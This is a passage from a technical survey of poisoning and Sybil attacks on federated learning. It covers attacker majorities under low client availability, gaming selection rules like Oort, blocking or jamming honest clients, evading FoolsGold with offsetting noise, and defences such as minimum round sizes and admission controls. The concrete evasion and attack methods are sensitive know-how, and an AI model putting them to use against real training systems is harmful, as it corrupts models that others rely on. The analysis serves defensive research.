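Attackers form a majority in about 3.4% of rounds, not 21%. At that rate, at least one attacker majority is practically certain within a few hundred rounds.

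The paper calls for some caution. It states a risk of about 21% at 3% availability, but its own formula gives 16%. Its reference list gives the wrong co-authors for Malinovsky and colleagues' paper, and there seems to be no trace of "SNOOP", an attack it cites. The formulas are standard, however, and can be checked without relying on the paper.

Lower availability doesn't always make attackers more likely to reach the 0.33 threshold. When almost nobody is available, most non-empty rounds have a single participant, who is an attacker 15% of the time. The chance of reaching the threshold therefore falls back towards 15%, while the chance of an attacker majority rises towards 15%.

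Maric and Abbas also simulated training with the coordinate-wise median, on a simple problem where the best parameters are known. Attackers reversed the sign of their updates. The squared error fell below 0.001 over 300 rounds when 30% of clients were available, but stayed around 0.01 and kept jumping when 3% were available.

### Minimum round sizes and buffering

The simplest remedy is to skip rounds with too few participants. Maric and Abbas required at least eight participants at 3% availability, and the jumps in error disappeared.

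They describe this as eliminating the poisoning, which overstates its effect. By their formula, a round of exactly eight clients still has a 10% chance of reaching the 0.33 threshold. But the median can withstand three attackers in eight, and rounds where attackers are at least half of the clients become much rarer. The expected number of such rounds in 300 falls from about 15 without the minimum to less than one with it, partly because the server completes far fewer rounds.

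Requiring at least eight participants slows training. At 3% availability, only a quarter of rounds meet that threshold, so the server discards the other three quarters. In the simulation, training took nearly 300 time slots to approach its final error.

With buffering, the server keeps the updates from a thin round and adds those from later rounds until it has at least eight. With six updates arriving per slot on average, this takes about 1.8 slots, compared with 3.9 when the server discards thin rounds. In the simulation, buffered training was initially about as fast as training with no minimum, and it avoided the later jumps in error.

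If the server leaves the model unchanged while it waits, all the buffered updates are computed from the same parameters, so the only drawback is delay. The server should count each client only once, because a client that is always online could otherwise fill several places in the buffer.

A minimum of eight participants is low compared with the 37 that Allouah and colleagues' formula gives for 15% attackers, 300 rounds and 99% confidence. Collecting 37 updates at six per slot would take more than six slots. An operator could reasonably accept lower confidence if the server also limits how far a bad round can move the model.

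Some rounds have too few participants for an aggregation rule to work. In *SWB-DM*, Saranraj, Saranya and colleagues (2026) tested rounds of two participants drawn from 20 clients, six of which were attackers. Their version of the median returned the smaller of the two values for each parameter. An attack that reversed the direction of honest updates kept an image classifier at 10% accuracy, the level of random guessing, for all 20 rounds.

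Krum has no neighbours to compare when there are only two participants. In round 7 it selected a corrupted client, and all 545,098 parameters became infinite or undefined. A version of Krum that first checked the size requirement did not run, which stops training but preserves the last good model.

### Misjudging the number of attackers

Even in a large enough round, a trimmed mean or Krum needs an estimate of how many updates will be bad. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) analyses what happens when this estimate is wrong.

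Let $f$ be the actual number of attackers among $m$ participants and $\hat{f}$ the number the server assumes. If $\hat{f}$ is too low, a rule that meets its guarantee for $\hat{f}$ attackers can still fail completely, and training can diverge.

If $\hat{f}$ is too high, the rule remains safe but throws away honest information. The earlier lower bound on its relative error, $f/(m-2f)$, then rises to

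$$\frac{\hat{f}}{m - f - \hat{f}}$$

Chen and colleagues tested this with a trimmed mean, 16 clients and CIFAR-10 photographs. All clients took part in every round, and attackers sent random noise. The table shows accuracy for clients with very different data and clients with similar data.

| Values dropped at each end | No attackers, different data | No attackers, similar data | 4 attackers, different data | 4 attackers, similar data |
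|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 80.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 51.9% | 78.3% | 11.5% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 77.9% | 54.6% | 75.8% |
| 5 | 47.3% | 77.7% | 49.8% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 43.4% | 77.9% | 43.7% | 74.0% |

With four attackers, dropping one value too few lowered accuracy by 43 to 50 percentage points, while dropping one too many lowered it by at most 5. This suggests erring toward dropping too many. But where clients had very different data, preparing for seven attackers when there were none lowered accuracy by 22 points, so a server that always assumes the worst may lose a third of its accuracy when there are no attackers.

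Random selection makes the choice harder because the right number changes each round, while the server usually uses a fixed one. If 20% of enrolled clients are attackers and each round has ten participants, a round has two attackers on average.

| Values dropped at each end | Rounds with more attackers than that | Expected number in 500 rounds | Lower bound on relative error in an average round |
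|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 161 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 12% | 60 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 3.3% | 16 | 1.00 |

A server that trims exactly the overall share of attackers will still trim too little in a third of rounds, when random selection draws a larger share. Trimming enough to protect against most of those rounds triples the lower bound on the error in ordinary rounds.

Saranraj and colleagues set the assumed number of attackers per round for Krum and a related rule to the population average, rounded down, because a real server can't know how many attackers are in each round. Their own rule, a variant of the trimmed mean, drops a share of values at each end equal to the assumed share of attackers plus five percentage points. A version that trimmed less collapsed at attack levels that this one withstood.

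Bulyan, a related rule, combines repeated Krum selection with a trimmed mean and requires at least $4f+3$ participants, where $f$ is the assumed number of attackers. With 11 participants, accuracy was about 52% when $f$ was two, which exactly meets the requirement. Accuracy fell to 10% when $f$ was three, which requires 15 participants. Saranraj and colleagues attribute the drop to the unmet requirement.

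This can't be the whole explanation. In the case where Bulyan worked, four of the 20 enrolled clients were attackers, and a random draw of 11 contains three or four of them 37% of the time. The requirement was almost certainly broken at least once over ten rounds, but Bulyan still worked, so breaking the requirement can lead to failure but doesn't always.

Maric and Abbas recommend adjusting the trimming to the size of each round, but they did not test this. Allouah and colleagues choose the smallest tolerance that the sampling risk allows, which is a better-founded method. It still requires an upper limit on the attacker's share of enrolled clients, and the operator of an open system may have no good way to obtain one.

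### Avoiding the problem with full participation

If every client takes part in every round, attackers' share of participants always equals their share of enrolled clients. Li and colleagues relied on this in their experiments. In an earlier version of their paper, *Tackling Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2024), Allouah and colleagues observe that most previous work on Byzantine clients also had the server query every client in every round. In a 2021 analysis, Data and Diggavi allowed for random selection but assumed that attackers made up less than a third of every sample.

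Full participation is realistic for a few hospitals but not for phones, and testing with it can make an aggregation rule look safer than it would be when few clients take part in each round. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* gets part of the benefit of full participation by combining new updates with stored ones from absent clients. This keeps attackers' updates a minority of those the server aggregates, even when attackers are most of the round's participants.

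## How attackers use the absence of honest clients

An attacker can keep their clients online all the time, while honest clients are online only when their owners' habits allow. In the running example, the attacker controls 2% of enrolled clients. If all clients are equally available, random selection gives the attacker a majority of the selected clients about once in 80 million rounds. If the attacker's clients are always online and only 5% of honest clients are, this happens about once in 25 rounds.

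### The attackers' share of available clients

Let $N$ be the number of enrolled clients and $q$ the share that attackers control. At a given moment, a fraction $a$ of the attackers' clients and a fraction $h$ of the honest ones are available. The server can then choose among $Nqa$ Byzantine clients and $N(1-q)h$ honest ones, so the attackers' share of available clients is

$$s = \frac{qa}{qa + (1-q)h}$$

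When $a = h$, this is just $q$. The effect of unequal availability is easier to see in the ratio of attackers to honest clients:

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{a}{h}$$

If attackers are always online ($a = 1$) and 5% of honest clients are available, this ratio is 20 times as high among available clients as among enrolled ones. A server that selects clients at random draws from the available ones, so $s$ replaces $q$ in the formula for majorities by chance.

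The table solves the running example for 200 attackers who are always online, 9,800 honest clients and rounds of ten.

| Honest clients available | Attackers' share of available clients | Rounds with 5 or more attackers (median fails) | Rounds with 6 or more (majority) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,800 (100%) | 2% | 0.00007% | 0.000001% |
| 1,960 (20%) | 9% | 0.11% | 0.009% |
| 980 (10%) | 17% | 1.6% | 0.25% |
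| 490 (5%) | 29% | 13% | 3.9% |
| 294 (3%) | 40% | 38% | 17% |
| 196 (2%) | 51% | 64% | 39% |
| 98 (1%) | 67% | 93% | 80% |

When honest availability falls from 20% to 5%, the attackers' share triples, but they become more than 400 times as likely to hold a majority in a round. Google saw about a fourfold fall in availability between the busiest and quietest hours of the day.

At 5% availability, larger rounds can still protect the server. With 30% attackers, 97 participants per round were enough to keep the risk of an attacker majority in any of 500 rounds below 1%, and 690 clients are available here. At 2% availability, larger rounds no longer help because the 200 attackers outnumber the 196 honest clients. A round of 101 clients has an attacker majority about 55% of the time, and a round of all 396 available clients always has one.

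Average availability can hide much of this risk. If honest availability is 8% for half of the day and 2% for the other half, and the server runs the same number of rounds in each half, attackers have a majority in about 20% of rounds. If availability were a constant 5%, which is the same average, they would have a majority in about 4%. Nearly all of the attacker majorities occur when availability is 2%, so attackers can behave honestly during the other half of the day, when an attack would probably fail, and still do most of the damage they are capable of.

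When few honest clients are available, the attacker also has clients in nearly every round. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Kairouz et al.) points out that continuous participation lets an attacker adapt the attack as training progresses.

### An early test with 50 clients

In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when attackers are more likely to be selected than honest clients. They simulated 50 clients over 200 rounds, with five clients participating in each round and their updates combined by plain averaging. Every client held a random portion of the same data set, so honest clients had similar data.

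The attackers could change only the labels on their training data. For example, they relabelled dogs as cats in CIFAR-10, a set of photographs, and coats as shirts in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing. The team measured recall, the share of test images from the attacked class that the model still labelled correctly. With five attackers among the 50 clients, and attackers and honest clients equally available, recall fell by about 6 percentage points on photographs and by 2 to 10 points on clothing. Other classes hardly changed.

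They then varied when attackers took part. When attackers took part only before round 75, recall dropped during those rounds but recovered quickly afterwards, and the final model was about as good as one trained without an attack, though a few runs on photographs needed an extra 50 to 100 rounds to reach that level. When attackers took part only from round 75 onwards, recall swung sharply from round to round, and final recall depended heavily on who was in the last round. If that round included at least one attacker, final recall was on average 12 points lower on photographs and 24 points lower on clothing than if everyone in it was honest.

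In the availability test, attackers again joined from round 75. Tolpegin and colleagues set the chance that each place in a round went to an attacker to values from 0.6 to 0.9. They call this chance the attackers' availability, but it corresponds to $s$ in the formula above, not to $a$. With five attackers and five places, attackers have a majority in about 68% of rounds at 0.6 and 99% at 0.9, so the test mostly covered rounds in which attackers had a majority.

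When attackers were at least 10% of enrolled clients, recall fell further with each increase in the parameter, and the losses exceeded 20%. With fewer attackers, raising the parameter made little difference; two attackers, for instance, can fill at most two of the five places.

Recall again recovered quickly. It fell by as much as 40 to 60 points when a round had three or four more attackers than the one before, and rose by about as much when a round had three or four fewer.

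The experiment shows that attackers gain from being selected more often, but not how they would achieve this. If five attackers were always online, a value of 0.6 would mean that an average of only 3.3 of the 45 honest clients were available, and a value of 0.9 would mean an average of 0.6. The team did not test a robust aggregation rule, though a median would probably not have helped in the rounds that attackers dominated.

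Their own defence collects updates from many rounds and projects them onto two dimensions, where malicious and honest updates form separate clusters. It worked when 2% to 20% of clients were attackers. If attackers supplied most of the updates, the updates would still form two clusters, but the server could not safely treat the larger one as honest.

The fast recovery may also be specific to this attack. Honest clients have plenty of correctly labelled dogs, so each honest round works directly against the false labels, which it would not do against a backdoor. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning via Critical Learning Periods*, give another reason for doubt, citing evidence that even small errors during certain periods of training permanently reduce accuracy. Their attackers detect these periods from the size of the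 updates and adjust the number of malicious clients each round to match, which attackers who can choose when to be online are well placed to do. The method made existing attacks up to 6.85 times as damaging, with fewer malicious updates overall.

### Blocking honest clients

Attackers can also raise their share by making honest clients unavailable. In the running example at 5% availability, blocking 294 of the 490 available honest clients would leave 196 and give the attackers a majority. Waiting until the server has selected a round's participants takes less effort. If three of ten participants are attackers, blocking five of the other seven leaves the attackers with three of five. A server that requires at least eight updates would reject this round, but the attackers would still have prevented it from making progress.

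An attacker needs some control over the network to block clients, for example through a compromised router or a radio jammer. *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning* (Severi, Jagielski et al., 2022) studies an attacker who drops traffic from chosen clients. The attacker wants the model to fail on one class of data that only a few clients hold, such as text in a minority language.

Encryption hides the updates but not who sends them. The attacker also joins as an ordinary client, receives the model each round and tests it on examples of the target class. If the model has improved on that class, the attacker credits the improvement to every client that took part in the round. These scores are inaccurate for any single round, but clients that hold the target class average higher scores over many rounds. After 30 rounds, the attacker starts blocking the clients with the highest scores.

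The team tested this on handwritten digits with 100 clients, and on clothing images and encyclopedia articles with 60 clients each. Ten clients took part in each round, and 15 of the total held the target class. The table shows the final accuracy on that class when traffic was encrypted.

| Clients blocked | Digits | Clothing | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 55% | 53% |
| 5 at random | 82% | 53% | 54% |
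| 5 with the highest scores | 78% | 38% | 6% |
| 15 with the highest scores | 71% | 1% | 0% |

Blocking five well-chosen clients reduced accuracy on the target class of articles to nearly zero, while blocking clients at random had almost no effect. Overall accuracy fell by only about 1% on average, so an operator might not notice the attack. The attack was weaker on digits because the scores identified fewer of the right clients, finding 7 of 15 after 70 rounds, compared with almost 12 for the articles. An attacker who could observe only 20 of the 60 clients still reduced accuracy on the target class of clothing by 44% of its original value.

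These attacks don't require false updates, so a median or Krum has nothing to filter out. Blocking also adds to the effect of poisoning. In a test on digit data, with unencrypted traffic and a server that clipped updates, accuracy on the target class fell from 80% to 59% when the attacker blocked seven clients, to 66% when seven clients sent poisoned updates, and to 40% with both.

In Severi and colleagues' defence, the server calculates the same scores and doubles the selection chances of the clients that help most with the target class. In the example from their introduction, blocking five clients lowers accuracy on a class of articles from 87% to 17%, and the defence raises it to 96%. (The starting accuracy in their results table is 53%.) The server must know which class to protect and have examples of it. Attackers could presumably also double their own chances of selection by sending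 helpful updates at first.

### Jamming one sensor

Wireless clients are easier to block because a nearby transmitter can drown out their signals. In *Jamming Attacks on Federated Learning in Wireless Networks*, Shi and Sagduyu (2022) simulated ten radio sensors that learned to tell two types of signal apart. All ten took part in each of 100 rounds, and the model reached 94.4% accuracy without an attack.

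Jamming one sensor's messages to the server lowered accuracy to 84.8% at worst, when the target was the sensor with the least accurate local model. This sensor's loss probably did the most damage because its data was unlike the other sensors' data. Jamming the server's messages to one sensor could lower accuracy further, to 63.1% when the attacker chose the sensor with the best local model. Random guessing would give 50%. With a randomly chosen sensor, accuracy stayed at 95.1%.

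A jammer cannot easily measure the accuracy of each sensor's model, so Shi and Sagduyu had it listen for three rounds and compare each local model with the average. When the jammer targeted the server's messages, this was enough to find the sensor whose jamming did the most damage. The jammer also had to keep attacking the same target. Accuracy was 93.5% when it jammed two sensors in some rounds and none in others, with the same average effort.

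The larger effect depends on how the simulated system handles a missed message. A sensor that does not receive the new model keeps training its old one, and the server keeps averaging the result into the shared model. In ordinary federated averaging, a client that does not receive the current model cannot take part, so jamming it would only remove its data. The results also vary a lot between sensors, and jamming the server's messages to one of the ten raised accuracy to 96.2%.

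### The theory of adversarial unavailability

Methods that correct for participation bias usually assume that clients drop out at random, or at least that each returns within some time limit. *Federated Learning in the Presence of Adversarial Client Unavailability* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) drops both assumptions. In its model, the server selects clients at random each round, and an adversary then stops up to a fraction $\epsilon$ of them from responding. The adversary knows everyone's data and everything that has happened so far, but cannot send false updates.

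The result below is for strongly convex (bowl-shaped) losses. The error is the expected squared distance between the final and the best parameters, for the best possible algorithm against the worst adversary and the hardest problem:

$$\frac{\epsilon\,(G^2+\sigma^2)}{8\mu^2} \;\le\; \text{error} \;\le\; \frac{8\,\epsilon\,(G^2+\sigma^2)}{\mu^2}$$

$G$ measures how much the clients' data differ, $\sigma$ measures the random noise in their updates, and $\mu$ is the minimum curvature of the loss. The bounds differ by a factor of 64, but both are proportional to $\epsilon$, and neither shrinks with longer training.

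The part of the lower bound that contains $G$ comes from comparing two cases. In one, all clients have the same loss. In the other, a fraction $\epsilon$ of them have a different loss, and the adversary always silences exactly those clients. The server receives the same updates in both cases, so it cannot find the right answer in both. Suppose groups A and B are equally large, always available and have their best values at 0 and 1. If the adversary always silences a fifth of all clients, all from group B, plain averaging settles at 0.375 instead of 0.5.

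The part with $\sigma$ remains even when all clients have the same kind of data. Each update contains random noise, which normally averages out. An adversary who sees the updates before deciding whom to silence can remove those whose noise points in one direction, so that the remaining noise pushes the model the other way in every round. This works only if the adversary can silence different clients each time.

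A small change to federated averaging comes within a constant factor of this limit. The server multiplies the sum of the updates by a constant instead of dividing it by the number of updates received. If only one of ten selected clients responds, plain averaging gives its update full weight, whereas the modified rule gives it a tenth. This would also help against an attacker who stops the other clients from responding and then sends a false update, but only if the server limits the size of updates.

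Su and colleagues tested the method with 100 clients, ten selected per round, and an adversary who could silence up to eight of the ten. It outperformed plain averaging, MIFA and several robust aggregation rules on CIFAR-10. The stated guarantee covers $\epsilon$ only up to 1%, far below the 0.8 in this test. The proof extends to larger fractions with weaker constants, but at $\epsilon = 0.8$ it would still require clients to have fairly similar data, and in this test their data was very different.

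### Gaming the selection rule

The discussion so far assumes that the server selects at random among available clients. Many systems instead prefer clients that seem fast, useful or reliable, and attackers can imitate all three qualities. *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2022) warns that selection creates a new vulnerability because malicious clients can change their behaviour or data to look more attractive.

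Speed is the easiest quality for attackers to imitate because they can skip the training. Google's system invites 30% more clients than it needs and uses the first updates to arrive. Suppose the server in the running example invites 13 clients and keeps the first ten updates, with honest availability at 5%. If attackers always respond first, they supply a majority of those ten whenever they control at least six of the 13 clients. This happens in about 14% of rounds, compared with 4% if speed plays no role.

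Other rules rely on what clients report about themselves. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Client Selection in Federated Learning*, list rules that prefer clients with more data, higher losses, larger updates or shorter training times. The reason for preferring high losses is that the model has most to learn from data it handles badly. *Oort* (2020) combines several of these ideas. For a client with $n$ examples, it calculates

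$$U = n \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \text{loss}_k^2}$$

and reduces this score if the client is slower than a target time. An honest client with 100 examples and a loss of 1 on each scores 100. An attacker who claims 1,000 examples and a loss of 2 on each scores 2,000.

Such rules are attractive because they speed up training. In simulations with up to 1.66 million clients, *Oort* reached a target accuracy 1.2 to 14.1 times as fast as random selection. It includes some protection against clients that report false losses. The server caps scores, for example at the 95th percentile, then draws at random among the high scorers. It stops favouring a client after selecting it more than ten times. It also reserves some places for clients it has not tried, giving priority to the fast ones.

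In the running example, once the server has tried all 10,000 clients, roughly 500 are at the cap. These include all 200 attackers if they report huge losses. When everyone is available, attackers make up about 40% of this top group, 20 times their share of enrolled clients. When only 5% of honest clients are available, the group contains 200 attackers and about 15 honest clients. Honest clients just below the cap would lower the attackers' shares somewhat. Even with the limit of ten selections per client, the attackers can fill about 2,000 places, enough for 200 rounds of ten clients.

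In the published robustness test, some clients had randomly wrong labels, which raised their losses, and *Oort* still did better than random selection. The test does not cover this attack because those clients did not coordinate or adapt their reports to the selection rule.

Attackers can also fake reliability, though it takes longer. In *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe an on-off attack in which a client behaves well until it has a good reputation, sends bad updates for a while, and then behaves well again to recover its reputation. They also note that clients may exaggerate their computing power or data to get selected. A server that instead gives priority to rarely available clients has a similar weakness, because it rewards attackers for staying away until they want to attack.

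Some rules in the survey by Fu and colleagues exclude clients whose updates point away from the overall direction of the round. This can remove a few attackers, but in a round where most clients are attackers, it would remove the honest clients.

### The argument from production systems

The main objection to this is that real attackers control far less than 2% of clients. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) points out that research on attacks and defences often assumes attackers control 20% to 50% of clients. For a keyboard app with a billion installations, even 25% would mean 250 million compromised phones. The paper argues that an attacker who can only change the data on phones might reach 0.1% of clients, and one who breaks into phones to control their updates might reach 0.01%.

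The argument that large-scale attacks are unlikely rests largely on cost. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each, rent a network of hacked ones or compromise a popular app. They would then have to avoid detection and keep their code working as the training software changes. An attacker with such resources could make money more easily through bank fraud or stolen passwords. An insider at the app's maker might control a double-digit share of clients, but would probably also control the server, which is a different problem.

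In the paper's experiments, simple server defences (clipping, the trimmed mean and MultiKrum) kept the loss of accuracy from attacks at these shares to 1 percentage point or less. When attackers controlled the updates of 0.1% of clients for 5,000 rounds, MultiKrum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, and clipping lost less than 5%. Plain averaging was less robust. On handwriting, the paper's introduction reports that accuracy fell from 83.4% to 73.4% when attackers controlled the updates of 0.01% of clients, but its results section puts the loss at about 2 points.

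Two features of these tests favour their conclusion. They measured a model's highest accuracy during training, so an attack that ruined the model near the end would hardly change the result. They also covered only attacks on overall accuracy, and Neves later showed that a patient attacker controlling 0.1% of clients can plant a backdoor.

More importantly, Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that dropouts affect honest and compromised clients equally ($a = h$ in the formula). Without this assumption, an attacker who controls 0.1% of enrolled clients and keeps them always online has about 2% of the available clients when 5% of honest clients are available. That share is 20 times larger, but it gives the attacker a majority in only about one in 80 million rounds of ten clients, so the objection still holds at this level of availability. Shejwalkar and colleagues also found that the number of participants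 per round made little difference to attacks on robust rules, but they tested this with 1% attackers and at least 25 clients per round, where a majority by chance is practically impossible.

The next table shows how low honest availability must fall before attackers who are always online become dangerous. The last column is for rounds of ten clients.

| Attackers among enrolled clients | Attackers are half of available clients | About one attacker majority in 500 rounds |
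|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 5% |
| 2% | 2% | 11% |
| 5% | 5% | 28% |

Availability of 0.5% is plausible because it counts only the share of honest clients connected to the server at the moment of selection. In large systems, Google's pace steering deliberately spreads out connections by suggesting when phones should reconnect. Suppose 40,000 of 10 million honest phones, or 0.4%, are connected. An attacker with 0.1% of enrolled phones who ignores the suggested times and reconnects at once would then have about 20% of the connected phones, unless the server turns away those that return too early. That would still almost never produce a majority in rounds of several hundred phones, but it would be 200 times the attacker's enrolled share.

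This gives some support to experiments with larger shares of attackers, which remain common. *XFED* (2026) simulates 10,000 clients with 100 selected per round. Against the SignGuard defence, the paper's measure of damage rises from 22 with 5% attackers to 73 with 20%. If attackers are always online and only 5% of honest clients are available, attackers need to be 0.26% of enrolled clients to make up 5% of available ones, and 1.2% to make up 20%. These enrolled shares are still well above the limits that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) allows attackers to control any number of clients short of half, which it describes as a common assumption. Low availability among honest clients can justify testing a high share of attackers among participants, but it does not justify assuming that this share stays below half.

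The argument from cost is also much weaker for small systems. At $25 per phone, 2% of a billion clients would cost $500 million, while the 200 clients in the running example would cost $5,000. An attacker who can create identities without buying devices would pay even less. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) assumes $1 per fake client. In one of its experiments, adding 1,458 fake clients to 3,400 honest ones (30% of the total) lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems block such identities, but an open system may have no way to do so.

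## Fake identities and control over who may join

In the running example, the attacker controls 200 of 10,000 enrolled clients, but an open system may let the attacker register more. The only limit is the resources needed to register each identity, so every bound on the attacker's share assumes that each identity takes a certain amount of resources.

Suppose an attacker has $5,000 and faces 9,800 honest clients. At $25 per identity, the earlier estimate for a cheap phone, the attacker can buy 200 identities, or 2% of those enrolled. At $1 each, the attacker can buy 5,000, or 34%, and at one cent each, 500,000, or 98%. If only 5% of honest clients are available, the attacker can match their number with 490 identities that are always online.

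### Douceur's argument

Sybils are identities that one party creates to pass as many parties. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur asked how a computer can know that two unfamiliar identities on a network belong to different parties. It can rely on a trusted authority, test the identities itself, or trust identities it has already accepted to vouch for them. Douceur proved that the last two options have severe limits.

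A test has to be a task that one machine could not do twice in the time allowed. But the weakest honest machine must also be able to pass, so an attacker with 100 times its resources can pass as 100 identities. The server must also test everyone at the same time. Otherwise, an attacker can use the same machine to pass under any number of names, one after another.

Vouching makes things worse because, if a newcomer needs the support of $q$ accepted identities, an attacker who gets $q$ identities accepted can vouch for any number of others. Even an attacker with a single weak machine can get several identities accepted if honest machines test newcomers at different times, because the attacker can show a different identity to each group of $q$ testers. With 9,800 honest testers and $q = 100$, the attacker gets 98 identities.

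Clients in an open federated system join and leave throughout the day, so the server can't test all of them at once. It could test each round's candidates together, but an attacker could use new identities in the next round, and a fast machine could still pass as many slow ones. Douceur concluded that, without a central authority, the conditions needed to prevent fake identities are unrealistic in any large system. Some systems rely on such an authority without acknowledging it. For example, a system that identifies machines by internet address depends on the organizations that allocate addresses.

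### FoolsGold and its similarity test

A few Sybils can be enough to poison a model if they target data that few honest clients hold. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) trained a digit recogniser on ten honest clients, each holding the images of one digit, then added Sybils that held images of 1s labelled as 7s. One Sybil made the model classify 36% of 1s as 7s. Two raised that to 96%, while accuracy on the other nine digits fell by less than two points. The two Sybils outweighed the only honest client that held any 1s.

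The FoolsGold defence does not require the number of attackers to be known. It assumes that Sybils with a common goal send updates that resemble each other more than honest updates do. The server adds up each client's updates over all rounds and compares the directions of these totals using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. A client's weight depends on its highest similarity to any other client.

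Suppose two Sybils have a similarity of 0.95 to each other, and no honest client has a similarity above 0.2 to any other client. Subtracting each client's highest similarity from 1 gives the Sybils a weight of 0.05 and the honest clients weights of at least 0.8. FoolsGold then rescales the weights so that the largest is 1 and pushes the rest towards 0 or 1, which leaves the Sybils with no weight. A further correction protects honest clients that resemble a Sybil. In one test, FoolsGold withstood 990 Sybils with only ten honest clients. It does worst against a lone attacker, because it detects attackers by their similarity to each other.

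Attackers can make their updates differ without weakening the attack. One Sybil adds a random vector to the poisoned update and another subtracts the same vector, so the sum is unchanged. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2020), in *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, found that this defeated FoolsGold when FoolsGold compared updates across all the model's parameters. The attack failed when FoolsGold compared only the most important tenth of the parameters or fewer, because the random vectors had little effect on those parameters.

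A more patient group can calculate how similar its members' updates are and send poisoned ones only when the similarity is low. If each Sybil attacks in a quarter of rounds, the group needs four times as many identities for the same influence. Fung and colleagues showed that enough Sybils can beat the defence this way, though attackers would find it hard to choose the right threshold without knowing how many honest clients there are.

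FoolsGold also requires the server to see individual updates, which rules out secure aggregation. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) points out that the memory and the number of comparisons grow quickly as clients are added. With 10,000 clients, there are about 50 million pairs to compare. The history of each client's updates is useful only if clients keep their names, because an attacker who rejoins under a new name starts with no history.

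### What each admission control proves

**Device attestation**, which Google's phone system uses, proves that a request comes from a genuine device running approved software. The device signs a statement with a key that the manufacturer built into it. This stops an attacker from simulating thousands of phones on one server, and as long as the software is intact, the attacker can influence an update only through the data on the phone. But genuine phones that an attacker owns still pass, so attestation only raises the price of an identity to roughly that of a phone, which the attacker in the running example could already afford. Honest owners of old or modified phones may fail, and excluding them adds to participation bias.

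**Verified credentials** prove that an issuer has checked who is behind an identity. For example, a health ministry might sign a statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a licensed hospital. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, ensuring that nobody gets two certificates requires a manual or in-person process in practice, and the issuer must also find and cancel lost or stolen ones. This is manageable for twenty hospitals, but for millions of phone owners it would be slow and expensive, and they would have to identify themselves to join a system meant to protect their privacy. A credential also doesn't show whether its holder will send honest updates, and a careless or corrupt issuer can give credentials to Sybil identities.

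A solved **computational puzzle** proves that someone has used processor time. In Douceur's version, the server sends a random number, and the client searches for values that, when hashed together with it, give a result ending in a set number of zero bits. Each extra zero bit doubles the expected work, but checking an answer is quick.

Solving a puzzle to join usually takes far too little computation to stop an attacker. In *OpenCLAW-Nexus*, Jia, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared their system with one that required five seconds of processor time for each new identity. At that rate, an attacker with one processor core can create 300 identities in 25 minutes and 9,800 in under 14 hours. The server could require a new solution every round, but that would also drain honest phones' batteries every round. Rangwala, Venugopal and Buyya (2025), in *Blockchain-Enabled Federated Learning*, add that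 the puzzles delay training and contribute nothing to the model.

**Financial deposits** show that someone has put money at risk. At $10 per identity, 490 Sybils would tie up $4,900. The attacker gets this back unless the server can show that they cheated, which is difficult when a poisoned update looks like an honest update from unusual data. Deposits also exclude honest people without spare money. A system can instead make influence proportional to the deposit, so that an attacker gains nothing by splitting one deposit among many identities. Wealthier participants can then buy more influence, and Rangwala and colleagues warn that participants with large deposits and poor data could dominate.

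**Limits on participation per identity** reduce the advantage of being always online, though they do not verify who a client is. Suppose the server runs 100 rounds a day with ten clients each, and 5% of honest clients are available at any moment. The 200 attackers, who are always online, would fill about 290 of the 1,000 places. If each identity may take part only once a day, they can fill at most 200.

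A limit on how often each client may take part does not stop attackers from saving all their turns for the hour when the fewest clients are available. Like the waiting periods that Sun and colleagues studied, the limit can leave rounds with few clients. It also requires the server to recognise returning clients, which Google's phone system avoids doing. An attacker can escape the limit by registering more identities, so it is useful only alongside a control that makes identities hard to obtain.

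### The health-records study

Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, measured how a credential check affects the model. They divided 546,028 hospital admissions among ten simulated hospitals and trained a model to predict which patients would die in hospital. All ten hospitals took part in each of the 50 rounds, and Sybils joined from round 10.

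The identity gate accepts an update only from a sender whose credential an issuer has approved. The performance measure is AUC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the model reached 0.874 with plain averaging and no attack. In the table, each Sybil (fake identity) trains on real records with the outcomes reversed.

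| Defence | 5 Sybils (33% of senders) | 10 Sybils (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, gate off | 0.741 | 0.250 |
| Clipping, gate off | 0.737 | 0.202 |
| Median, gate off | 0.883 | 0.186 |
| Krum, gate off | 0.889 | 0.113 |
| FoolsGold, gate off | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Plain averaging, gate on | 0.872 | 0.873 |

The median did slightly better than plain averaging behind the gate when a third of senders were Sybils. When half were Sybils, its AUC fell to 0.186, which is worse than guessing, because the model had largely learned the reversed outcomes. When the Sybils all sent the same random vector instead, the median's AUC fell from 0.892 at a third to 0.500 at half, where the model gave every patient the same score.

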